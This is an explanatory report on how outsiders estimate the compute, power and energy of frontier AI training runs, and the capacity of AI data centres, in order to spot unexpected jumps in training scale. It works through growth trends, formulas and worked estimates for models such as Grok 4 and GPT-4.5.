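# Monitoring the Compute and Energy of AI Training for Extreme Jumps

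## Training compute, power and energy, and how fast they grow

Training gives an artificial intelligence model its abilities. A new model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that start with random values. During training, computers feed the model examples or set it tasks, measure how far its output falls short, and adjust the parameters to make the next attempt slightly better. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run. Training has two main stages for the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large share of the text on the internet. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the adjustments favour high-scoring attempts. Until recently, pretraining took most of the computation. Reinforcement learning also gives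 better results at larger scale, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the US electricity industry's research institute, and developers have been expanding that stage too.

*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on the final run, which produces the released model. Most public figures, including those below, cover only final runs.

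### Units and scales

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Frontier models are the five or ten largest by training compute at the time of their release. Training a recent one takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ostrovsky calculates that if every person on Earth did one operation a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

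Specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do this arithmetic in parallel. A chip's peak performance is its top speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Since chips differ in speed, analysts count them in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* sets one H100-equivalent at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip with twice that speed counts as two.

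Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is power summed over time. A cluster of chips that draws 100 megawatts (MW) for 100 days uses 240 gigawatt-hours of energy, as does one that draws 50 MW for 200 days. The usual power figure for a data centre is IT power, which covers the computing equipment but excludes cooling and other overheads.

Anyone looking for a break in the growth of training compute needs a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples and steady multiplication forms a straight line. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that maintains the main public databases on the subject, estimates that training took 3.1×10²³ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2.1×10²⁵ for its GPT-4 (2023) and 5.0×10²⁶ for Grok 4 (2025), a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. Compute rose by 1.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over the 2.8 years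 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and by 1.4 over the 2.3 years from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The yearly pace therefore slowed slightly, from 0.65 to 0.59 orders of magnitude, although the second increase was 23 times the first in plain FLOP.

### Why a sudden rise would matter

More training compute has tended to give stronger models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes the effect of more compute, power and data as consistent, and EPRI points to "scaling laws", statistical relationships between compute and performance that have held over many orders of magnitude. Compute is a less reliable predictor of how well any single model performs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests with about a tenth of the compute, because better methods can substitute for more compute. Still, a developer that suddenly trained with ten times the expected compute would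 probably have a markedly stronger model, and the people who test models for dangerous abilities would have had no reason to prepare for it.

Rules based on a fixed compute threshold have a similar problem. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it by mid-2025. Epoch AI warns that such regulation must either cope with a large number of models or raise its threshold over time. Crossing a fixed threshold also doesn't show whether a model is far above the trend.

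EPRI reports that the cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, that trained Grok 3 drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, which gives planners some notice, but smaller ones can be built much faster. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky.

### From chips to FLOP and megawatts

Four quantities determine the compute of a run:

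training compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that put training on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 25,000 of them at full speed would complete 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about a third. Epoch AI based its estimate on the hardware and training duration, so this utilisation figure is an assumption, not a measurement.

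The energy of the same run is the number of chips, times the power that each draws with its share of servers and cooling, times the duration. The number of chips and the time appear in both products. What separates compute from energy is therefore how much arithmetic the equipment completes per unit of electricity, and the growth rates follow by division:

energy growth = compute growth ÷ efficiency growth

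power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)

EPRI works through the second line with rounded historical figures. Each year, compute grows by a factor of 4, run duration by 1.26 and efficiency by 1.4, so power grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4 = 2.27. On the same inputs, energy grows by a factor of 2.9. Epoch AI attributes the gap between compute and power growth over the past ten years to a 12-fold gain in hardware efficiency, an 8-fold gain from lower-precision arithmetic and a 4-fold increase in the length of runs. At a factor of 4 a year, compute rises about a million-fold in ten years. Dividing by the hardware and precision gains gives a rise in energy of about 11,000-fold, and dividing again by the increase in run length gives a rise in power of about 2,700-fold.

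A chip running at lower precision stores each number in fewer bits, which makes the numbers coarser and the operations faster. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and each operation counts as one FLOP either way. A developer that switched a training run from 16-bit to 8-bit could in principle double its training compute on the same chips in the same time, using nearly the same amount of electricity. EPRI doubts that developers will achieve the full doubling in practice, because coarser numbers can make training work less well and utilisation can fall.

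New chips can similarly raise a site's compute without raising its power use. EPRI estimates that Nvidia's B200, which first shipped in late 2024, does about 60% more arithmetic per watt than the H100. A 100 MW site that replaced its H100s with B200s and also halved its numerical precision could perform up to 3.2 times as much compute at constant power, and monitoring electricity use alone would not detect the increase.

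As EPRI acknowledges, the division is limited as a forecasting tool because its terms influence one another. A more efficient chip may lead a developer to train a bigger model at the same power, even though the formula alone would predict lower power use.

### Current rates of growth

The table gives the latest public rates, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets where the analysts provide them. The compute and chip-sales rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. The yearly rates for the largest site are calculated from published doubling times.

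| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× (4–6×) | 5 months | since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Computing capacity of the largest single site | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| IT power of the largest single site | 2.3× | 10 months | since mid-2024 |
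| Power draw of frontier training runs | 2.1× (1.9–2.2×) | 11 months | since 2010 |
| Duration of frontier training runs | 1.4× (1.3–1.5×) | 2 years | since 2020 |
| Energy efficiency of widely used AI chips | 1.4× | 2 years | since 2019 |

The rows are roughly consistent. If training compute grows 5 times a year and training durations grow 1.4 times, clusters must deliver about 3.6 times as many FLOP/s each year. The record for a single site has grown nearly that fast, at 3.3 times a year based on Epoch AI's doubling time. The record site's power has grown 2.3 times a year, based on the doubling time in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Dividing the growth in FLOP/s by the growth in power gives 1.4, the same as the yearly gain in chip efficiency. They match partly because Epoch AI calculates the power of some sites from their chips.

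Chip sales are harder to reconcile with the first row, because training compute has grown twice as fast per year as the supply of new chips. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 of that gap. The remaining factor of 1.4 must come from single runs using a larger share of all chips, from higher utilisation or from lower precision. None of these trends can continue indefinitely. The growth rates also cover different periods. The training compute average since 2020 includes 2023, when quarterly chip sales were growing about sixfold a year, and it may hide a more recent slowdown in frontier training. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown in chip sales since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

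Hardware also improves in steps that smooth yearly growth rates don't show. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, came to account for most spending. A surge in compute just after such a changeover would be less surprising than the same surge in a year without one.

EPRI estimated that the largest training runs each drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025 and projected 1 to 2 GW by 2028. Extrapolating the 2.1-fold annual growth trend from 150 MW in mid-2025 gives about 400 MW for late 2026, but no public measurement of a 2026 run supports that figure.

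### How long a run can last

Developers have scaled up training partly by making runs longer, and many now last more than 100 days. Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year, and argues that this growth will soon reach an economic limit. A run is locked into the chips and methods available when it starts, so a competitor that starts a few months later can use better ones, finish on the same day and end up with a better model.

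If a training run must finish on a fixed date and lasts *L* years, its result is proportional to *L*·e^(−*gL*), where *g* is the continuous rate at which chips (per dollar) and algorithms together improve. The factor *L* reflects the longer running time, and e^(−*gL*) reflects the older chips and algorithms that come with an earlier start. The result is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's median inputs are a 3-fold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, so *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40. This gives a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, beyond which a longer run gives a worse result.

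Uncertainty in the inputs gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and much of that uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve. If they improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same formula would give less than six months. On the current trend, frontier runs reach the limit around May 2027, but the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached it.

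Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, though the rates in the table imply a share nearer to a fifth since 2020. Once runs stop getting longer, either compute growth will fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, or developers will enlarge their clusters faster and power growth will rise from 2.1 times a year towards 2.9. Epoch AI, summarising its joint work with EPRI, expects power growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year and single runs of 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. An observer who tracked only power could therefore see its growth speed up sharply around 2027 while training compute kept growing at the same rate.

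### The largest known run, and the missing ones

Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run in 2026. According to Ostrovsky, its final run used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If the largest run's compute grew fivefold each year from then, it would reach roughly 5×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's total.

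The hardware for larger runs exists. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, the most of any known site. The largest known site in February 2025 had 200,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, first by IT power, with 1,037 MW to Colossus 2's 946 MW. New Carlisle has less compute despite its greater power because its chips do less arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so a 10% lead is weak evidence that New Carlisle has more power.

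Information about training runs has become scarcer. OpenAI published enough detail about GPT-3, and Google about its 2022 model PaLM, for outsiders to calculate their compute. Neither company has done so for most of its later models, nor has Anthropic for its models. Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance and xAI published more up to mid-2025, and Epoch AI rates its estimates for several of their models as high-precision. Where details are lacking, Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average (interval 1.1 to 5.0). It gives no figure for some models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's figures can also be inconsistent. One of its lists gives 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and another gives 2.1×10²⁶, a difference larger than half a year of growth in frontier training compute.

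## Estimating the compute and energy of a single training run

How precisely an outsider can estimate a training run's compute depends on what the developer has disclosed. If the sizes of the model and its training data are public, analysts use them to count the operations. If they know only the hardware, they calculate how much arithmetic the chips could have done. Without either kind of information, they infer compute from the run's cost, the chips the developer had at the time, or the model's test scores. In *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, Epoch AI gives priority to counting operations when the first two methods are both possible, because hardware-based estimates usually need an assumption about utilisation.

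### Counting operations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Engineers call this the forward pass. To learn from the token, the computer then makes a backward pass, in which it works out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token:

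training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token used twice in training counts twice. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP.

Llama 3.1 is a dense model, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give 6.0×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above Llama.

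The formula is approximate, as Epoch AI's worked example shows. The original transformer, the 2017 translation model from which today's language models descend, has about 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.6×10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0×10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from about 61 million parameters in tables where the model looks words up without doing any arithmetic. This error mostly disappears in models with hundreds of billions of parameters, because such tables make up a tiny share of the total. The formula also undercounts compute for long inputs, because it leaves out some of the arithmetic that relates each token to the others, which involves no parameters and grows with the length of the input.

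Some developers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two. Mixing the conventions would make an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

### Calculating from hardware

The second method uses the number of chips, their peak performance, utilisation and time. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 days of work on a single Nvidia V100 chip, or the equivalent on many. It didn't specify the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 30%:

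2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1×10²¹ FLOP

Utilisation is the least troublesome of these assumptions. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50%, so a wrong guess within that range changes the result by a factor of 1.7 at most. Similarly, the published figures in a forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, vary less than twofold over six years. The evidence is limited, though, because Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute, and developers that publish the figure may not be typical of those that don't.

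The number format can matter more. The MedBERT paper reports training a medical language model for a week on one V100, but not the number format or whether the training used the chip's specialised matrix units. According to Epoch AI, these details alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

The largest errors arise when outsiders have to guess the number of chips and the duration. Epoch AI grades its estimates by 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. An estimate with only utilisation missing still counts as Confident. GPT-4 is graded Speculative because its hardware and duration come from second-hand reports. The top of its interval, 31 times the estimate, is 6.5×10²⁶ FLOP, but the reported 25,000 A100s couldn't have exceeded 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP in 95 days even at full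 speed. The upper part of the interval is plausible only if those reports were badly wrong.

Chip-hours also differ slightly from an operation count because they include repeated work. When a run crashes, engineers restart it from the last saved copy, and the chips redo the arithmetic done since that save. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens counts that arithmetic only once.

### Inferring compute from cost or test scores

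If a developer reveals what a run cost, dividing that cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware method converts to FLOP. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million to $80 million, the low end buys 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP at $3 per H100-hour and 30% of the chip's 16-bit peak. The high end buys 1.9×10²⁶ FLOP, about 18 times as much, at $1.50 an hour and 50% of the chip's 8-bit peak. For the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cost a similar amount according to comments from Anthropic, Epoch AI estimated a narrower range of 1.1×10²⁵ to 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP.

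Some estimates depend on others. The start-up Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4×10²⁴ FLOP on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Any error in the GPT-4 figure carries over to calculations like this one. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 1.0×10²⁵ FLOP because Inflection had reported that amount for the model's predecessor, which Inflection-2.5 outperforms.

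Test scores are the last resort for estimating training compute. Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known and, for each test, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. For a model whose compute is undisclosed, it uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the model's score, then takes the median across tests. To check the method, Epoch AI left out each model with known compute in turn and estimated its compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, an efficient model, was 4.6 times too high, and the one for Llama 3 405B was about a third too low.

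This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for jumps in compute. The estimate will be too high if a developer has found a better way to train, and too low if a huge run has produced a disappointing model. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which improve their answers by working through a problem at length before replying. Nearly all leading models are now reasoning models, so the method is of little use for current frontier runs.

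Estimation errors can make it unclear even whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI placed 33 models above that threshold and listed another 22 that it believed were below it but couldn't confidently rule out.

### What counts as part of the run

A precise estimate still requires an accounting boundary, a rule for which computation counts toward the model. The narrowest common choice is final-run compute, which covers all the training that produced the released model's parameters, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. This includes the training of any earlier base model that the developer built on. Development compute adds experiments, abandoned runs and any other computation the developer used to arrive at the model.

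Published figures don't always count the same stages of training. Epoch AI's database includes the compute for pretrained base models in the total but records later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in a separate column. Leaving out everything after pretraining used to make little difference. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training until new reinforcement-learning methods arrived around September 2024. It cites an estimate that developers could then scale up this later training tenfold every four months. At that pace, later training would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months.

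The compute used in reinforcement learning is also harder to count. The model generates many attempts, each requiring a forward pass, and learns from only some of them. An outsider needs to know how many tokens the model generated as well as how many it trained on. Generating text tends to use chips less fully than pretraining does, so an hour of reinforcement learning may involve far fewer FLOP than an hour of pretraining on the same chips.

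If a larger "teacher" model generates some of the text used to train a smaller model, the compute used to train the teacher could count towards the smaller model's total. Epoch AI leaves open whether it should. Generating this synthetic data takes much less compute than training the teacher. At two operations per parameter per token, a teacher with a trillion active parameters would need about 2×10²⁴ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens.

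GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how much the choice matters. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces part of Epoch AI's database, lists GPT-5 at about 6.3×10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4.5 at about 4.0×10²⁶. The other inputs in the table are assumptions that OpenAI has not confirmed: that reinforcement learning added 30% to pretraining compute, that GPT-4.5 was the teacher, and that a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 research and development compute went into GPT-5.

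| What counts towards GPT-5 | FLOP | Multiple of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 4.8×10²⁵ | 0.8 |
| Final run | 6.3×10²⁵ | 1 |
| Final run and the training of the teacher | 4.6×10²⁶ | 7 |
| A tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute for 2025 | about 10²⁷ | 15 |

The last row is based on a projection, cited by Epoch AI, that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on such compute in 2025. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% of the chip's peak 8-bit throughput, that buys about 10²⁸ FLOP. This total is probably too high, since experiments often use chips less efficiently than large runs do.

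Evidence from 2024 suggests that final training runs account for a small share of R&D compute spending. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's R&D compute costs that year at $5 billion. The estimate relies on figures OpenAI had shown investors, some of which were projections, and on Epoch's assumption about how OpenAI spreads research costs over several years. The midpoints of Epoch's input ranges for GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, imply that its final run cost about $370 million, or 7% of the total.

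The choice of boundary can even determine whether compute appears to rise or fall. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, final-run compute very likely fell, but Epoch AI thinks total development compute probably rose. Including the teacher model's compute multiplies GPT-5's total by seven, which exceeds the usual fivefold growth in a year, so a series that switched boundaries could show a jump that never happened. Any rule with a compute threshold must therefore also specify the boundary.

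### From compute to energy: Grok 4

Grok 4's training run, estimated at 5×10²⁶ FLOP, is a useful test of converting compute to energy. An H100 has an 8-bit peak of 1.979×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 30% utilisation it completes 5.94×10¹⁴ FLOP each second. Dividing the total by this rate gives 8.4×10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 230 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kW per chip, including overheads, the run used about 330 GWh. On 100,000 chips it would have taken 97 days and drawn 140 MW, which is within EPRI's range for the largest runs of 2025.

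The 1.4 kW figure is based on the H100's maximum draw of 700 W. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server (a ratio taken from Nvidia's H100 server) and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in a modern building, which gives 1.38 kW.

Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 itself used 310 GWh. It multiplied 246 million H100-hours by 1.28 kW per chip, a figure that uses higher overheads (2.03 for other computing equipment and 1.2 for the building) but assumes that average draw was three-quarters of the peak. The two results differ by only about 5%, but they aren't independent, since both rely on vague public statements from xAI about how much computation it used. Epoch AI describes the uncertainty in the chip-hours and FLOP as significant but doesn't give an interval.

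The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chip-hours (millions) | Energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 230 | 330 |
| Compute three times lower | 78 | 110 |
| Compute three times higher | 700 | 980 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 350 | 490 |
| Utilisation of 50% | 140 | 200 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, still at 30% | 470 | 660 |
| 1.28 kW per chip | 230 | 300 |
| 1.7 kW per chip | 230 | 400 |

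The compute estimate contributes the most uncertainty and power per chip the least. Physical limits narrow the range of plausible compute somewhat. For example, 700 million chip-hours would have occupied 200,000 H100s, the capacity of the largest known site in February 2025, for nearly five months.

The compute estimate also depends on the number format. Performing 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million chip-hours would require 29% of an H100's 8-bit peak or 57% of its 16-bit peak, and 57% is above the typical range. The published figures therefore fit best if xAI did much of the training in 8-bit. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, the same chip-hours would give 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP. Low utilisation in reinforcement learning could also reduce the total. If that stage took half of the chip-hours and completed a fifth as many FLOP per hour as pretraining, the total would fall from 5×10²⁶ to 3×10²⁶ FLOP, while electricity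 use would stay nearly the same.

Estimating compute from energy is even harder. A run that used 330 GWh could have completed 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at 30% of their 16-bit peak. On B200s at 50% of their 8-bit peak, using EPRI's figure of a 60% gain in arithmetic per watt, it could have completed 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP. Even an exact electricity reading would leave a fivefold range in the compute estimate, as much as frontier training compute grows in a year.

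Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the run in two ways, from rental prices and from chip depreciation plus the price of power. Both gave $490 million, but they used the same chip-hours, so their agreement is little evidence that the chip-hours are right. The comparison with a town of 4,000 Americans in Ostrovsky's article fits Epoch AI's figure for all US energy use, about 81 MWh per person a year, which includes fuel for vehicles and industry. The 310 GWh is about as much electricity as 31 average wind turbines generate in a year.

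### Evidence on individual models

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute have risen about sixfold. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from test scores. Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's spending based its estimate on hardware instead. It used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and the duration at 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentile for both). The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about 185 million chip-hours. At the rate assumed above for Grok 4, that is 4.0×10²⁶ FLOP, which matches the more recent database figure.

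The estimates range from 9×10²⁵ FLOP, for the smallest cluster and shortest run at 30% of the 16-bit peak, to 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP, for the largest cluster and longest run at 50% of the 8-bit peak. Even the lower figure exceeds the estimate from test scores, probably because GPT-4.5 performed worse than its compute would suggest. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 weaker at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

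In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company trained the model across several while "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times the compute of GPT-4, the target was about 2.1×10²⁶ FLOP. His account also means that an estimate based on one cluster could miss some of the chips.

The evidence that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is largely indirect. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could get better results by expanding reinforcement learning on a smaller model, and that competition left it no time to expand reinforcement learning at the scale of GPT-4.5. The database figures for the two models differ by a factor of 6.3. If each figure had a 90% interval of a factor of 3 and the errors were independent, the interval for their ratio would be a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7,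 and GPT-4.5's total would still be larger. With intervals of a factor of 10, the ratio would be uncertain by a factor of 26, and it would be impossible to tell from the figures alone which model used more compute.

Epoch AI rated its Grok 3 estimate as high-precision, but that figure has changed too. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP, while the later copy in *Power & grid demand* has 10^26.5, or 3.2×10²⁶. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate partly on what it knew about Grok 3, so an error in one would probably affect the other.

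None of these revisions came from a developer publishing a total. Anthropic has come closest to correcting outside guesses, by commenting on the cost of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Amodei also ruled out the use of a larger or more expensive model, as a teacher or otherwise, in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI had to compare the larger Claude Opus 4 with Anthropic's smaller models to reach a speculative range of 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶ FLOP.

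Outsiders have even less information about the leading models of 2026. For Anthropic's Mythos models, they have to assume every input. For example, 200,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days at 40% of their 8-bit peak would complete 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP, but assuming half as many chips or twice as long a run would be equally defensible.

OpenAI has revealed slightly more about GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. According to Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial press, the training run was OpenAI's largest to date, and pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate campus in Texas. This matches Epoch AI's prediction a year earlier that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. Caijing also reports that earlier models played a large part in supervising the training, so the boundary question applies here too.

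The report doesn't state the chip type or the training duration. If the GPUs were Nvidia Blackwells, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, and ran for 90 to 165 days at 30 to 50% of their 8-bit peak, 100,000 of them would have performed 1.2×10²⁷ to 3.5×10²⁷ FLOP. Training in 16-bit would halve both figures. Fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would have reached about 3.3×10²⁷ FLOP by that month, so on these assumptions GPT-6 Astra was at or below the trend. But "more than 100,000" sets no upper limit on the number of GPUs, and the calculation excludes reinforcement learning.

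## Estimating a data centre's capacity from outside

Outsiders can often estimate the computing capacity available for a training run even if the developer discloses nothing about it, because large data centres are visible from above and require building permits. The fullest public set of such estimates comes from Epoch AI, whose database covered 96 AI data centres in late November 2026, with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. For most sites, analysts estimate IT power from the cooling equipment, then use that figure to estimate compute.

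### Finding a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database explains that leads come mostly from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. After The New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, analysts searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land, where they recognised the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Some discoveries are accidental. A search for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, also turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

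From above, a data centre looks like a warehouse or a factory, so analysts search for the equipment on and around it. Cooling units are rectangles with fans on top, and sit on the roof or beside the building. Diesel backup generators stand in rows along its sides. A substation is nearly always nearby. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab with cables and boxes on it, while in China it is often inside a building.

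Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to date land clearing and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less, and a recent image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars.

Permits can give earlier notice than images, since companies file them before they build. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and many local governments put the applications online. These list the number and size of the generators and often include blueprints and the owner's name. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, but some install much less, especially at the largest sites, so generator capacity alone is an unreliable guide to the site's total capacity. Plans also change after filing. Company statements supply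 some of the missing information. Crusoe, which develops the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gave that site's power capacity and number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report.

### From cooling equipment to IT power

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can do. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to model how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The site's IT power then follows:

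IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Analysts multiply IT power by a further ratio, the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), to get the power of the whole facility. They assume a PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless they have better evidence.

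One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit lists the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat removal. The permitted flow therefore corresponds to 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

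This agreement is good evidence about the size of the towers, but weaker evidence about the computers inside. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW. It would be lower if Google had installed spare cooling.

### From IT power to chips

When Epoch AI knows which chips a site has and how many, it can calculate the IT power directly, and it trusts this result more than one based on cooling. Usually it has to work in the other direction:

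number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the rest of the server and is 1.82 for an H100, as in the Grok 4 estimate. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the servers and is 1.14. Each H100 therefore needs 1.45 kW of IT power, and 100 MW supports about 69,000 of them. With the more efficient B200s, the same 100 MW would provide about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

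The type of chip therefore matters a great deal, but satellite images don't show it. Analysts infer it from the site's owner and opening date, using a separate dataset on which companies own which chips and assuming that chips enter service a quarter after their sale. They assume B200s for a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025, and a mix of the sixth and seventh generations of Google's own chips, called TPUs, for a Google building from early 2026. The ownership data in turn rely on clues such as Nvidia's statements about how much of its revenue comes from large cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for that dataset. The ownership figures for xAI come from estimates of xAI's data centres, so using them to estimate those data centres would be circular. Epoch AI avoids this by using only the independent parts of the ownership data.

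The table compares sites from the database overview with three that have their own pages: Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Site and main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta (Nvidia) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Colossus 2 (Nvidia) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
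| Omaha (Google) | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, China (Huawei) | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Horinger, China (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

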